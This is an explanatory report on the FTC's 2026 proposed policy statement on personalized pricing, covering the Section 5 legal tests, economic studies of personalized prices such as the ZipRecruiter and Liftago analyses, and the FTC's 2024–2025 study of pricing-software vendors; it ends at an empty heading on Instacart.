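# The FTC's 2026 proposal on personalized pricing

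## What personalized pricing is and what the FTC can do about it

On 19 August 2026 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) proposed a policy statement on personalized pricing, the use of data about a person to set the price that person sees. Under the *Proposed Enforcement Policy Statement Regarding Personalized Pricing* (2026), a business is likely to break Section 5 of the FTC Act, which bans unfair or deceptive commercial practices, if buyers expect one price for everybody and it personalizes prices without telling them. The FTC has no power to ban personalized pricing in all circumstances, as its chairman, Andrew Ferguson, acknowledged in the announcement. Whether it can act against a seller therefore depends on what the seller did and on legal tests that the agency wrote down more than forty years ago.

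### A carton of milk at several prices

Suppose a grocery chain sells a carton of milk for $4 in its shops and through a delivery app. The price is uniform if the chain offers it to every buyer at the same place and time. A uniform price can still vary between cities with different taxes and costs, and from week to week.

Now a snowstorm is coming and the whole town wants milk, so the chain raises the price to $4.60 for everyone there. This is dynamic pricing, in which the price changes with supply and demand, regardless of who the buyer is. The FTC's proposed statement gives the example of ride-hailing fares that differ between two adjoining neighborhoods because supply and demand differ. The law firm Baker McKenzie (2026) advises companies to distinguish dynamic from personalized pricing by the data that goes into the pricing model. The weather and the stock of milk are market conditions,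 while the number of children in a customer's home is data about that customer. A system that uses both kinds of input produces a price that is both dynamic and personalized.

In a price test, the app shows $3.80 to a randomly chosen half of its customers and $4.20 to the other half, so that the chain can learn how sales respond to price. Two neighbors may see different prices at the same moment, but only because they were randomly assigned to different groups. A shopper who compares two screens cannot tell a price test from a personalized price. Shoppers sometimes object to price tests. *Personalized Pricing* (Antonie, Bruno and colleagues, 2025) describes the backlash after Amazon reportedly tested different prices for DVDs in 2000. The company apologized, said that customers' demographics had played no part in the test prices, and refunded thousands of people.

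Group discounts use a fact about the buyer. If a grocery chain takes 10% off for people over 65 on Tuesdays, the price depends on age, but the chain announces the rule and anyone can see whether they qualify. An ordinary loyalty offer is similar. Milk costs $3.70 with a card, and any customer can get one.

Loyalty programs also make the categories harder to separate. If the app sends a coupon to one cardholder but not another because of what each has bought before, the chain is personalizing the price, even though everyone sees the same figure on the shelf. *Surveillance Pricing 6(b) Study* (FTC staff, 2025) describes a hypothetical pharmacy that leaves its regular customers out of a promotion on over-the-counter medicines, because it infers that they will buy anyway, and sends the discount codes to occasional buyers it might lose. The regulars pay the normal price and may never learn of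 the discount.

In a simple example of personalized pricing from the FTC's proposal, a grocery chain charges a delivery customer more for milk because its data show that several children live in the household. Such a price is usually based on an estimate of the customer's willingness to pay, the highest price at which that person would still buy. The price need not equal that estimate. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose definition Antonie and colleagues quote, requires only that each consumer's price be a function of his or her willingness to pay. Critics often call the practice surveillance pricing, as the FTC did when it opened a study of it in 2024.

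Some well-known cases fall near the edge of the definition. In 2012 the office supplier Staples reportedly gave lower online prices to people who lived closer to rival stores. A shopper's location is personal data, but here it reflected local competition, which is a market condition. The travel agency Orbitz reportedly showed pricier hotels to people who used Mac computers. Orbitz said it did not offer the same room at different prices. If that is true, it personalized the order of the search results but not the prices.

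### From data to a price

A seller cannot observe a customer's willingness to pay, so it has to estimate it from what the customer does. The grocery chain starts with its own records of what each account bought, when, at what price and with which coupons. Its website and app collect more data. A cookie, a small file that a site stores in a visitor's browser, lets the site recognize the same device later, and software components in apps serve the same purpose. In January 2025 the FTC reported that retailers can track shoppers' mouse movements and the items they leave unbought in online carts, and use this information to tailor prices. The chain can also buy data from other companies, and it can link a customer's activity in its shops and its app, so that their response to a discount at the till affects the discounts they get on their phone.

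The chain then uses a machine-learning model to predict how likely a shopper is to buy at each possible price. The model is a program that finds statistical patterns in past examples and applies them to new cases. Here, each example consists of a shopper's data, the price the shopper saw, and whether they bought. Ordinary sales records can skew the predictions. If the chain used to cut prices when demand was weak, its records will contain many low prices alongside low sales. Price tests avoid this problem because they set prices at random.

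*Personalized Policy Learning through Discrete Experimentation* (Zhang, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) shows how to test a few levels of a price or reward and then choose a level for each person, including levels between those tested. A neural network uses each user's characteristics to estimate a response curve, which predicts the user's response at any level. The researchers tried this on a social media platform, using payments for posting videos instead of prices. The experiment covered 12.3% of the platform's users for one week in August 2021, with four reward sizes and a control group that got nothing. When the researchers left one reward size out of the training data and predicted its average effect, their error averaged 2.25%, compared with 7.18% to 43.59% for other methods. They also chose rewards for groups of users left out of training, and came within 2.22% of the best available result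 on average. These results are for groups, and predicting a single person's behavior is harder.

With predictions in hand, the system picks a price. For each shopper it looks for the price *p* that gives the largest expected profit, (*p* − *c*) × *P*(*p*), where *c* is what the carton costs the chain and *P*(*p*) is the predicted probability that this shopper buys at *p*. Say that the carton costs the chain $3, and that the model gives these invented figures for two customers, Ana and Ben:

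| Price | Chance that Ana buys | Expected profit from Ana | Chance that Ben buys | Expected profit from Ben | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $3.50 | 95% | $0.475 | 90% | $0.45 | $0.925 |
| $4.00 | 90% | $0.90 | 40% | $0.40 | $1.30 |
| $4.50 | 70% | $1.05 | 10% | $0.15 | $1.20 |

If the chain must charge both the same, its best price is $4.00, which brings in $1.30. If it can charge them separately, it raises Ana's price to $4.50, lowers Ben's to $3.50, and expects to bring in $1.50.

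The chain can do this without two price tags by posting $4.50 for everyone and sending Ben a coupon for a dollar off. The 2025 paper *How does online shopping affect offline price sensitivity?* models a retailer that estimates each customer's sensitivity to price, calculates the most profitable set of prices for that customer across several brands, and delivers those prices through targeted coupons and emails.

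Whether Ana accepts the offer or closes the app without buying, her response becomes an example for the next round of training. FTC staff found that some tools produce new price recommendations monthly, while others do so minute by minute.

Income can affect Ana's price even if she never tells the chain what she earns. A data company can train a model on people whose incomes it knows, from a survey for example, and apply the model to her. Suppose that 30% of the chain's customers have high incomes, and that 60% of those customers own a particular expensive phone, compared with 20% of everyone else. Among owners of the phone, the high-income share is then 56%. Suppose also that half of the high-income customers live in a particular ZIP code, compared with 15% of the others. Among phone owners in that ZIP code, the high-income share rises to about 81%, provided that phone ownership and ZIP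 code are unrelated within each income group. A company that assumed all of these people had high incomes would still be wrong about roughly one in five.

The chain may not need that estimate. Suppose its model uses only purchase records, phone types and ZIP codes. If people with a certain phone in a certain ZIP code have tended to keep buying at higher prices, the model will recommend higher prices for them. Income can therefore influence the result even if the chain removes it from the data.

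Other traits work the same way. In one of the FTC staff's hypothetical examples, a shopper picks fast delivery for infant formula, and the retailer infers that the shopper is a rushed parent who cares less about price. *When Agents Shop for You* (2026) summarizes a 2020 study by the economist B. R. Shiller, which found that browsing history alone was highly effective for approximating the most a buyer would pay. Opting out may not protect a person. Antonie and colleagues cite work by Daron Acemoglu and others, who argue that firms can use data from people who share it to infer the traits of similar people who don't.

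### Section 5 and its two tests

The FTC enforces both consumer protection and antitrust law. Its broadest consumer protection power is Section 5, which prohibits "unfair or deceptive acts or practices in or affecting commerce." Congress kept the wording general because any list of bad practices would soon have been out of date, and it left the agency and the courts to work out the meaning. "Deceptive" and "unfair" have separate tests, and a practice that meets either one is unlawful.

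The test for deception comes from a letter that the FTC sent to Congress in 1983, the *Policy Statement on Deception*. It has three elements:

1. There is a representation, omission or practice that is likely to mislead the consumer.
2. The consumer is acting reasonably in the circumstances.
3. The representation, omission or practice is material, meaning that it is likely to affect what the consumer chooses or does.

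The FTC doesn't have to show that anyone was deceived, only that people were likely to be. Leaving out information can be deceptive if consumers needed it to keep a reasonable belief from being false, but sellers have no general duty to disclose everything that would be useful. The second element protects sellers from liability for unreasonable readings of what they say. The letter quotes an old decision that a baker isn't liable just because a few people may believe that all Danish pastry comes from Denmark. But if a claim has more than one reasonable reading, the seller is liable if any of them is false. The FTC presumes that express claims are material, and has found information about cost to be material in past cases. Where it can't presume what consumers believe or care about, it may need evidence such as a survey. The FTC also said it would look closely before bringing a deception case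 over a product that is cheap, often bought and easy to judge, because a seller who depends on repeat customers has little reason to mislead them. Two commissioners dissented from the letter, but most federal appeals courts have since adopted its three elements.

Unfairness has its own letter, which the FTC sent to two senators in 1980, and Congress later put the core of it into the FTC Act. Again there are three elements:

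1. The practice causes, or is likely to cause, substantial injury to consumers.
2. Consumers cannot reasonably avoid the injury.
3. Benefits to consumers or to competition do not outweigh it.

The injury is usually financial. Trivial and speculative harms do not count, and hurt feelings ordinarily do not either, but a small loss to each of many people can be substantial. The second element asks only whether buyers could reasonably have avoided the injury. They could avoid almost any injury by hiring experts to test every product first, but the FTC does not expect that of anyone. When the agency weighs benefits, it looks at the net effect of the practice and includes the burdens of a remedy, such as paperwork and weaker incentives to innovate.

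A practice can be deceptive or unfair without being both. To prove deception, the FTC must show that people were likely to be misled about something that mattered to them, but it does not have to weigh the practice's harms against its benefits. It must weigh them to prove unfairness, which it can do even if nobody believed anything false.

When the FTC has reason to believe a company is breaking the law, it can issue a complaint. An administrative law judge hears the case, either side can appeal to the full Commission, and a company that loses there can go to a federal appeals court. The FTC can also ask a federal court directly for an injunction. It has strong powers to gather information before bringing a case. Under Section 6(b) of the FTC Act, it can also order companies to answer questions for a market study without accusing them of anything. On 28 October 2026, the FTC ordered nine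 airlines, ride-sharing companies and food-delivery firms to supply information for a study of personalized pricing.

The FTC's power to impose financial penalties is narrower. According to the agency's overview of its authority, revised in July 2025, a company can owe civil penalties if it violates a final order against it, knowingly breaks an FTC rule, or does something it actually knows the FTC has ruled unlawful in a litigated case against someone else. The overview does not list a first violation of Section 5 on its own as grounds for penalties. To win refunds for consumers after an administrative order, the agency must show in court that a reasonable person would have known the conduct was dishonest or fraudulent.

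### Why a policy statement is not a rule

A rule on personalized pricing would give the FTC much more leverage, but rules are slow to make. The agency must have reason to believe the practice is prevalent, define the unlawful conduct specifically, and offer informal hearings at which interested parties have limited rights of cross-examination. The August proposal is for a policy statement, which is not subject to these requirements.

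A policy statement tells the public how an agency intends to use powers it already has. According to a 2016 Congressional Research Service report, an agency can bring a case against a company for breaking a rule, but not for ignoring a policy statement. If the agency applies the policy in a particular case, it must defend the policy "just as if the policy statement had never been issued." Federal law does not require an agency to ask for comments before issuing a policy statement, but the FTC asked for them anyway and later moved the comment deadline from 18 to 25 September 2026.

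If the FTC finalized its statement and sued the grocery chain over the price of milk, it would still have to allege a violation of Section 5, or of some other existing law or regulation, and prove every element. The FTC acknowledges this at the end of the proposal, adding that the statement gives no one any rights and does not bind the agency or the public. The chain could therefore face a lawsuit even if it followed the statement fully, and it could win in court despite having disregarded it.

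The Administrative Conference of the United States (ACUS), a federal body that studies how agencies work, has described why businesses often follow policy statements that do not bind them. An enforcement case can be ruinously expensive even for a company that wins, and the possible sanctions can be so severe that the company will not risk a ruling. Some businesses also operate under laws that nobody can comply with perfectly, which gives them a reason to stay on good terms with the agency. Baker McKenzie told its clients to treat the August proposal as a warning of enforcement and a sign that a rule might follow.

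## What economists had found about personalized prices by 2025

To prove that a personalized price is unfair, the FTC would have to weigh the harm to buyers against any benefits. Economists usually measure how buyers fare by consumer surplus, the total difference between what buyers would have paid and what they do pay. Personalized pricing can raise or lower it, depending on which buyers the seller can tell apart.

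### Five buyers and one seller

Suppose five people want a product that costs the seller nothing to supply. The most they would pay is $10, $8, $6, $4 and $3. If the seller must charge everyone the same, its best price is $6. Three people buy, which brings in $18, while a price of $8 or $4 would bring in $16. The person who would have paid $10 pays $4 less than that, and the one who would have paid $8 pays $2 less, so consumer surplus is $6. The other two people don't buy, although both would have paid more than the product cost to supply.

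Data let the seller sort the buyers into groups and choose the most profitable price for each group:

| Groups the seller can tell apart | Prices | Profit | Consumer surplus |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $6 | $18 | $6 |
| {10, 8, 6} and {4, 3} | $6 and $3 | $24 | $7 |
| {10, 8} and {6, 4, 3} | $8 and $3 | $25 | $6 |
| {10, 8}, {6} and {4, 3} | $8, $6 and $3 | $28 | $3 |
| Every buyer | Each buyer's maximum | $31 | $0 |

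If the seller can identify the two people with the lowest values, it can offer them a price of $3 and keep the price the same for everyone else, as with a student discount. Profit rises by $6, consumer surplus rises by $1, and nobody is worse off. If the seller instead separates the buyers with values of $8 or more from those with values of $6 or less, total consumer surplus is the same as under the uniform price, but it is distributed differently. The top two buyers each pay $2 more, the $6 buyer pays $3 less, and the $4 buyer now buys the product and gains $1 of surplus. A seller that knows every buyer's exact value charges each of them that amount, which leaves no consumer surplus.

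Real data also sort people less neatly. Suppose the $8 buyer looks just like the $4 and $3 buyers, perhaps because all three live in the same area. The seller's best price is then $3 for these three and $6 for the other two. Nobody pays more than under the uniform price, and consumer surplus reaches $10. If the data instead group the $10 buyer with the $4 buyer, the seller charges those two $10 and the rest $6. The same three people buy as under the uniform price, but consumer surplus drops to $2.

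In 2015 the economists Dirk Bergemann, Benjamin Brooks and Stephen Morris proved that, with a single seller, some way of grouping buyers will produce any division of the gains from trade that meets three conditions: the seller earns at least its uniform-price profit, consumer surplus is not negative, and profit and surplus together do not exceed what efficient trade would create. Dubé and Misra quote the result in *Personalized Pricing and Consumer Welfare* (2022). In a large market with equal numbers of these five kinds of buyer, consumer surplus could therefore be anything from nothing to $13 for every five people. The maximum is the full $31 of value less the seller's $18 uniform-price profit. Finding where in this range a particular company's data would put consumers requires measurement.

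### A price experiment at ZipRecruiter

Dubé and Misra ran pricing experiments in 2015 with ZipRecruiter, a website that charges employers a monthly fee to match them with job seekers. They studied new customers from small firms, typically with fewer than 50 employees, for whom the fee was $99. Each firm filled in a form about itself and the job before it saw a price. In the first experiment, from late August to late September, 7,867 firms each saw one of ten randomly assigned prices between $19 and $399. Doubling the price from $99 to $199 cut the share of firms that subscribed by only a quarter.

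The researchers turned twelve answers on the form into 133 variables, such as the state where the job was and whether it came with medical insurance. They then fitted a model in which the probability that a firm subscribes at price *p* is

*P*(*p*) = 1 / (1 + e^−(*a* + *bp*)).

Here *a* stands for how much the firm wants the service and *b*, normally a negative number, for how strongly price puts it off. Both depend on the firm's answers. A model with this many variables can fit chance patterns in the sample, so the researchers used LASSO, a method that drops variables that add little to the prediction. They ran it 100 times, each time giving the firms different random weights, to see how uncertain the estimates were. An extra subscriber costs ZipRecruiter almost nothing, so the most profitable price to charge each firm is the one that maximizes *p* × *P*(*p*).

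The best uniform price was $327. Personalized prices ranged from $126 to $6,292 and raised expected revenue per prospective customer by 19%, from $39.01 to $46.57. Consumer surplus fell by 25%, from about $95 per firm to $71. Yet 63% of the firms would have seen a price below $327, and the whole loss fell on a minority with very high prices. Small companies hiring part-time staff were the most likely to gain, while larger ones offering full-time work and generous benefits were the most likely to lose.

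The 25% loss is partly a guess, because about a quarter of the recommended prices were above $399, the highest price tested in the experiment. ZipRecruiter's managers would not charge more than $499, mainly because they feared annoying customers. With that cap, revenue was 8% higher than under the best uniform price, and consumer surplus was only 2% lower.

In a second experiment, from late October to mid-November, the researchers tried the capped prices on a new sample of 5,315 small firms. About a quarter saw $99, another quarter saw $249, and the rest saw a personalized price. Personalized prices brought in $41.59 per firm, 10% more than the $37.79 from the $249 price, and 15% of firms subscribed in each of these two groups. The difference in revenue narrowly missed the usual standard of statistical significance (*p* = 0.069), but both figures were close to the model's predictions.

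ZipRecruiter settled on $249 for everyone. Compared with that price, personalized pricing would have reduced consumer surplus by 11%. The median personalized price was $277, so more than half of the firms would have faced a price above $249. The 63% who benefit from personalization do so only in comparison with a price of $327, which ZipRecruiter did not adopt. None of them would have paid less than the original $99. The largest price increase, from $99 to $249, came from a price test and needed no personal data.

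Adding up dollars also counts every dollar equally, whoever gets it, so Dubé and Misra tried averages that give more weight to buyers with little surplus. If *V* is a buyer's surplus, the average is (mean of *V*^*r*)^(1/*r*). With *r* = 1 this is the ordinary average, and as *r* approaches 0 it becomes the geometric mean, which is higher when buyers' surpluses are more equal. Two buyers with surpluses of $1 and $9 have an ordinary average of $5 and a geometric mean of $3, while for two buyers with $4 each, both averages are $4. Uncapped personalization at ZipRecruiter lowered the ordinary average by 25% but raised the geometric mean by 1.2%. The two pricing policies had equal averages at *r* = 0.06, so a person has to care about equality nearly as much as the geometric mean implies to prefer personalization. Giving extra weight to buyers with little surplus is also harder to justify here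 than it would be for groceries, because these buyers are businesses, and a firm with little surplus may not need the service much.

Privacy laws often limit which data a company may use, so the researchers recalculated the prices for 62 combinations of six kinds of data, including location, job category and benefits. Under every combination, consumer surplus was between 13% and about 30% lower than under the best uniform price. But the loss did not grow steadily with the amount of data, since using all six kinds left buyers with 1.4% more surplus than using a certain three of them.

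The five buyers show how this can happen. A seller that can pick out only the $6 buyer charges that person $6 and everyone else $8, which leaves a surplus of $2. If it can also tell the top two from the bottom two, it cuts the price for the bottom two to $3, and the surplus rises to $3.

ZipRecruiter's customers had good reason to fill in the form truthfully, because the site also used their answers to find them candidates. They also could not easily compare prices, because each firm had to register before it saw one. A seller whose customers can easily disguise themselves would earn less from personalization.

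### Cab rides in Prague

Buchholz, Doval and colleagues (2025), in *Personalized Pricing and the Value of Time*, studied individual consumers, using their past choices instead of a form. Their data come from Liftago, a Prague ride-hailing app on which nearby taxi drivers bid for each trip. A rider might choose between a $7 car in four minutes and a $6 car in nine, and each choice is a clue to how that person trades money against time. The data cover 1.9 million requests from 114,000 riders between 2016 and 2018, according to the researchers' own summary in Microeconomic Insights, *Does Personalized Pricing Improve or Harm Welfare?*

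Because the same riders appear many times in the data, the researchers could estimate how sensitive each one was to price and to waiting. Riders valued an hour of waiting at $13.21 on average. The quarter who valued their time most valued it about three and a half times as highly as the quarter who valued it least. Time of day and location explained little of this variation, so a company that wanted to exploit the differences would need each rider's history.

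Liftago did not personalize prices, and riders paid what the winning driver had bid. The researchers simulated what would happen if the company set prices itself, for evening trips between the most common starting point and the most common destination:

| How prices are set | Average fare | Requests that lead to a ride | Platform profit | Consumer surplus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drivers' bids, as now | $6.18 | 62.6% | $0.417m | $1.109m |
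| By the platform, without data about the rider | $6.63 | 47.1% | $1.171m | $0.739m |
| Personalized by sensitivity to waiting | $6.61 | 47.6% | $1.179m | $0.739m |
| Personalized by sensitivity to waiting and price | $6.57 | 50.5% | $1.262m | $0.722m |
| By pickup time, without data about the rider | $6.51 | 47.8% | $1.179m | $0.751m |

Riders lose a third of their surplus when Liftago replaces the auction with its own prices, before it uses any personal data. They lose another 2% under full personalization. About 96% of the total loss comes from Liftago's power over prices.

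Personalization has a small effect on average but large effects on individual riders. Compared with the platform's uniform prices, 62.5% of riders gain. Those most sensitive to both price and waiting see their surplus almost triple, because the platform cuts their fares to keep them. The least sensitive riders lose half of their surplus.

In Prague, personalized pricing lowered fares for price-sensitive riders, which led to 7% more rides, and the combined gains of riders, drivers and platform rose by 5%. At ZipRecruiter, by contrast, the model predicted that about 12% of firms would subscribe under either the best uniform price or uncapped personalized prices. With no extra sales, buyers lost more than the company gained in profit.

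Charging more for a faster pickup gave the platform the same profit as personalizing prices by riders' sensitivity to waiting, and it left riders slightly better off than uniform prices did. The platform did not have to predict which riders were impatient, because those riders chose the faster car themselves. Uber and Lyft already offer discounts to riders willing to wait.

These are simulations on one route. They assume that drivers would stay with Liftago after losing three quarters of their profit from it, which is plausible only because the app accounts for a small share of what they earn. They also assume that riders would keep choosing as they did in the auction, but riders might choose differently if they knew that taking the fast car today would raise their fare tomorrow.

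### What browsing history adds

Most retailers have no record of customers choosing between price and waiting time, but many can get browsing data. Shiller tested the value of such data in a 2020 study, which he describes in *Discreet Personalized Pricing* (2022). Using a 2006 panel of about 60,000 internet users, he related each person's decision to subscribe to Netflix, which then rented out DVDs by mail, to their visits to nearly 5,000 other websites. Income and other demographics were relatively weak predictors of what a person would pay. The best predictor was the use of sites such as Amazon that deliver goods by mail. Dubé and Misra quote an earlier version of the study, in which setting Netflix's prices by demographics alone would have raised profit by just 0.8%. Based on several studies, including his own and the one at ZipRecruiter, Shiller puts the potential profit gain from using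 detailed data on individuals at around 10% to 50%.

The seller's gain depends on how precise its predictions are. In an example from Shiller, put here in dollars, buyers' values range evenly from $0 to $10, and the best uniform price is $5. If the seller knows that a buyer values the product at $7.50, it charges $7.50 and earns $2.50 more than at the uniform price. If it knows only that the value is equally likely to be $6.50, $7.50 or $8.50, its best price is $6.50. It then earns $1.50 more than at the uniform price, and the product is worth $1 more to the buyer than the price, on average.

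CCIA, a trade association for technology companies, makes a similar point in defense of personalized pricing. It argues that many stores deliberately price below their best guess of what a customer would pay, and that personalization in practice looks more like discounts for price-sensitive customers, who often have lower incomes. But a cautious seller does not always set a low price. If a buyer is equally likely to value a product at $2, $8 or $9, the seller does best to charge $8 and lose one sale in three.

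*The Value of Personalized Pricing*, by Elmachtoub, Gupta and Hamilton, derives limits on how much a single seller can gain from personalized prices. They divide the profit from perfect personalization by the profit from the best single price. For the five buyers, this ratio is 31/18, or about 1.7. It is 1 if all buyers value the product equally, because a single price then captures all the value. Their upper limit on the ratio also approaches 1 when values differ very widely. For example, if one person in ten would pay $100 and the others almost nothing, a price of $100 captures nearly all the value. Imperfect data reduce the gain by an amount that depends on the average size of the prediction errors. At ZipRecruiter, personalized prices based on all the answers earned 30% of what perfect predictions would have earned.

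Shiller's 2022 paper mainly describes a way to use personal data without showing two people different prices at the same moment. When a website predicts that an arriving customer values the product highly, it raises the posted price for everyone and keeps it there for a while. If the customer asks a friend to check, the friend sees the same price. Researchers who look for personalized prices by comparing several shoppers in quick succession would also find no difference.

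With this method, the seller loses some of the next visitors because they face a price meant for somebody else. In Shiller's simulations, the gains were largest for products of medium popularity. With precise enough data, the gain peaked at roughly 3,000 visitors per price period, and the method was not profitable for very popular products. Shiller did not identify a company that does this, but he noted that pricing software could end up doing it without anyone intending it.

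### What competition changes

The studies of ZipRecruiter and Liftago each concern one seller and leave out how rivals would respond. Suppose two shops sell similar goods that cost nothing to supply, and everybody buys from one shop or the other. Half the buyers prefer each shop, by amounts spread evenly from nothing to $4. With uniform prices, both shops charge $4, because a shop that went lower would lose more revenue from its existing customers than it gained from its rival's. If both shops know each buyer's preference, each can offer the other's customers prices as low as zero without cutting the price for its own. A shop therefore keeps a customer only if it charges no more than the amount by which that person prefers it. The average price falls to $2, and nobody pays more than $4. Jacques-François Thisse and Xavier Vives published a version of this argument in 1988.

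Rhodes and Zhou (2024), in *Personalized Pricing and Competition*, show that the effect of personalized pricing depends on market coverage, the share of potential buyers who buy from any of the firms. When coverage is high, for example because production is cheap or there are many firms, personalized pricing lowers profits and benefits consumers. When coverage is low, it raises profits and harms consumers. The intuition is that where nearly everyone buys, a customer facing a higher price would go to a rival, which can respond with an offer to that particular customer. Where many people go without, the customer's alternative is often to buy nothing, so the shop can set prices almost as if it had no rivals.

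Rhodes and Zhou also find that consumers can be worse off when only some firms have the data than when all or none do. An example much simpler than their model shows how. Shops A and B each have 10 loyal customers, and another 10 people buy wherever the price is lower. All 30 would pay up to $12, and the product again costs nothing to supply.

If neither shop has data, each charges all its customers one price. A shop can always earn $120 by charging $12 and selling only to its loyal customers, so it will never charge less than $6, the price at which selling to 20 people also brings in $120. Between $6 and $12, each shop has a reason to undercut the other, so neither settles on a fixed price and both vary their prices unpredictably. On average, each earns $120. The product is worth $360 to the buyers altogether, so they gain $120 after paying the shops $240.

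If both shops have data, they charge their loyal customers $12 and compete separately for the ten customers who shop around, whose price falls to zero. Each shop still earns $120 and buyers still keep $120 in total, but the buyers' share now goes entirely to those ten customers.

Now suppose only A has data. A can cut its price for the people who shop around and still charge its loyal customers $12. B has to give any price cut to its loyal customers too, so it still won't go below $6, and A therefore doesn't need to either. On average A earns $60 from the people who shop around, on top of the $120 from its loyal customers, while B earns $120 as before. Buyers keep only $60, half of what they keep in the other two cases.

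In this example, buyers as a group would gain as much from taking away A's data as from giving B the same data, but different people would benefit. A's loyal customers would prefer that A lose its data, because they would pay $12 if both A and B had it.

### How the FTC summarizes the research

The FTC calls the economic research limited and the effects on consumers unclear. It nevertheless concludes in its August 2026 proposal that personalized pricing is likely to increase profits, that some consumers gain while others lose, and that consumers become less likely to benefit as the methods grow more sophisticated.

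The evidence supports the claim about profits for a seller considered on its own. Personalization raised expected revenue at ZipRecruiter by 8% with the price cap and 19% without it, and raised simulated profit at Liftago by about 8%. Rhodes and Zhou found that competition can reverse this result in markets with high coverage. The FTC cites their paper only for its finding about unequal access to data, but says elsewhere that competition limits what sellers can charge.

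Both field studies are consistent with the claim that some consumers gain while others lose. In each, a little over 60% of buyers did better than they would have under the best uniform price, but consumer surplus fell because the other buyers lost more in total than they gained.

The FTC has thinner support for its claim about sophistication. The Liftago simulations support the claim. Personalizing by sensitivity to waiting left consumer surplus unchanged, and adding sensitivity to price reduced it by 2%. At ZipRecruiter, consumer surplus also tended to be lower when the prices used more kinds of data, but there were exceptions, and the share of firms that gained stayed at about six in ten under all 62 combinations of data. The FTC also cites pages of Dubé and Misra's paper that include an example with six buyers in which more detailed data raise consumer surplus from $3 to $4. The FTC marks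 the citation "cf.", which in legal writing signals indirect support, and quotes the paper's conclusion that the effect depends on which data a firm has.

The FTC cites Rhodes and Zhou's paper for the same claim, but the paper is about how many firms have data, not how good their methods are. In their model, if nearly everyone in the market buys, consumers gain when every firm can personalize prices. The FTC's claim is most likely to hold for a seller that has little competition and whose predictions are becoming nearly perfect, since perfect predictions would leave its buyers with no surplus.

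## 2024 and 2025: what became known about companies' use of personal data in prices

ZipRecruiter and Liftago let researchers use their data, and neither company went on to charge personalized prices. A company that does charge personalized prices has little reason to say so, and a shopper who sees only one price cannot tell how the seller set it. In 2024 the FTC began questioning the firms that sell pricing tools. In 2025 consumer groups compared what hundreds of shoppers saw on Instacart, and members of Congress pressed Delta Air Lines to explain its fares.

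### The FTC's orders to eight vendors

On 23 July 2024 the FTC used its Section 6(b) power to demand information from eight companies: Mastercard, JPMorgan Chase, Accenture, McKinsey, Revionics, Bloomreach, Task Software and PROS. All are intermediaries that supply software or advice to businesses that deal with shoppers. The FTC (2024) said it chose firms that advertised their use of AI and customer information to target prices. It asked how their products worked, where the data came from, who bought the products and for what purpose, and how they affected the prices people paid. The commissioners approved the orders 5–0.

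The orders covered any "targeted pricing solution," which they defined as a product that companies used, or vendors marketed, to set prices or decide availability for individual consumers based on location, purchase history "or any other variables." They also covered "user segmentation solutions," which sort people into groups or build profiles of them, as much advertising software does. A vendor could therefore fall within the study even if none of its clients had charged two shoppers different prices.

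Andrew Ferguson, then one of two Republicans on the Commission, supported the study in *Concurring Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson* (2024). He called personalized pricing ancient and commonplace for many products, such as insurance and credit, where a customer's details affect the seller's risk. But he wrote that online data now let sellers personalize prices that Americans "would not usually expect to vary from person to person." Two years later, the FTC's proposed statement would also depend on what buyers expect.

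Ferguson thought the study would be useful even if it uncovered nothing illegal. Congress and the states could draw on it when they wrote privacy laws, much as an earlier FTC report on meatpackers had led to a federal law in 1921. Consumers might also find the practice unfair or manipulative even if it was legal. But he objected to the name "surveillance pricing," which he called "an unfortunate exercise in question begging" because it implied wrongdoing before the FTC had investigated. Melissa Holyoak, the other Republican commissioner, also asked for neutral language in her concurring statement (Holyoak, 2024).

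### What FTC staff reported in January 2025

On 17 January 2025, three days before Donald Trump took office, the Commission voted 3–2 to let its staff publish early results. The staff had documents from six of the eight companies, all but JPMorgan Chase and Task Software. Some of the tools the staff examined recommend prices. Others sort shoppers into segments for advertising and coupons, or set the order in which a website lists its products.

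The tools also differ in how narrowly they target. A grocer might use pooled sales data on eggs or halal meat to set prices for a group of stores. Another tool could track one person's browsing and purchases in real time and help a company decide whether to offer that person a promotion. Some vendors disputed that clients used their tools to set individual prices.

The six vendors had at least 250 clients between them, including large regional grocers, clothing and hardware retailers, credit card issuers, car rental companies and online casinos. Some clients sold to other businesses. Several vendors said their tools raised revenue by 2% to 5%, and several said they raised margins by 1% to 4%. Some vendors measured the effect across all transactions and others for an average customer, so the figures are hard to compare.

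Lina Khan, who chaired the FTC at the time, said in the agency's press release that these results showed that retailers "frequently use people's personal information to set targeted, tailored prices." Her staff wrote more cautiously, mostly about what the tools can or could do. They did not report how many clients set different prices for different people, or how large the differences were.

The staff also described only hypothetical cases, six in all. In one, a sports betting site detects a visitor's cursor moving toward the button that closes the tab and shows a pop-up about popular events. In another, a health supplies company promotes stress-relief supplements to homeowners in a flooded area. In a third, a website classifies a shopper as a new parent and puts expensive baby thermometers on the first page of results. In the only case that involves different listed prices for the same product,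 an office supplies retailer sets each store's prices using those of a nearby competitor, and its website shows visitors the prices at the store closest to them. This resembles what Staples reportedly did in 2012, and it uses no personal data except the shopper's location.

The law firm BCLP's *Will This Be on the Exam?* (2025) similarly describes the staff paper's use cases as "solely hypothetical" and a companion paper as a roundup of past articles. The FTC said it can release information from a 6(b) study only after aggregating or anonymizing it to protect trade secrets. That explains the missing company names, but not the lack of a total for clients that personalize prices, since the figure of 250 clients is itself an aggregate. The staff were still collecting documents and may not have had such a total yet.

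Even a finished study of vendors would have left much unknown about how their clients set prices. Suppose a grocery chain licenses a tool that can adjust the price of milk by household size. The vendor can describe this function and produce the contract, but the chain may have left the function off or may use it only for coupons. The chain may also feed the tool its own customer data, as the staff found that clients often do. To learn what two customers paid for milk and why, the FTC would need the chain's records of the prices it showed them and the data it used. The FTC would also need an estimate of what the chain would have charged without personalization to determine whether either customer was worse off.

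Ferguson (2025), supported by Holyoak, opposed the release in *Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson*. The staff had compared their paper to the preprints that scientists circulate before publication. Ferguson answered that the FTC has to be more careful than a scientist with a draft because it can force companies to hand over information. He argued that publishing hypothetical cases instead of "robust factual findings" could damage trust in 6(b) studies, and that companies might cooperate less if they feared the FTC would release damaging material before they had given their side. He accused the majority of rushing to meet a political deadline and called for a "final, fact-based report."

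Ferguson became chairman that month. The FTC had not published a final report when it proposed its policy statement 19 months later, in August 2026. The agency had also asked the public to describe their experiences of surveillance pricing by 17 April 2025. According to Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief*, the FTC closed that request without explanation.

### Shoppers compare prices on Instacart

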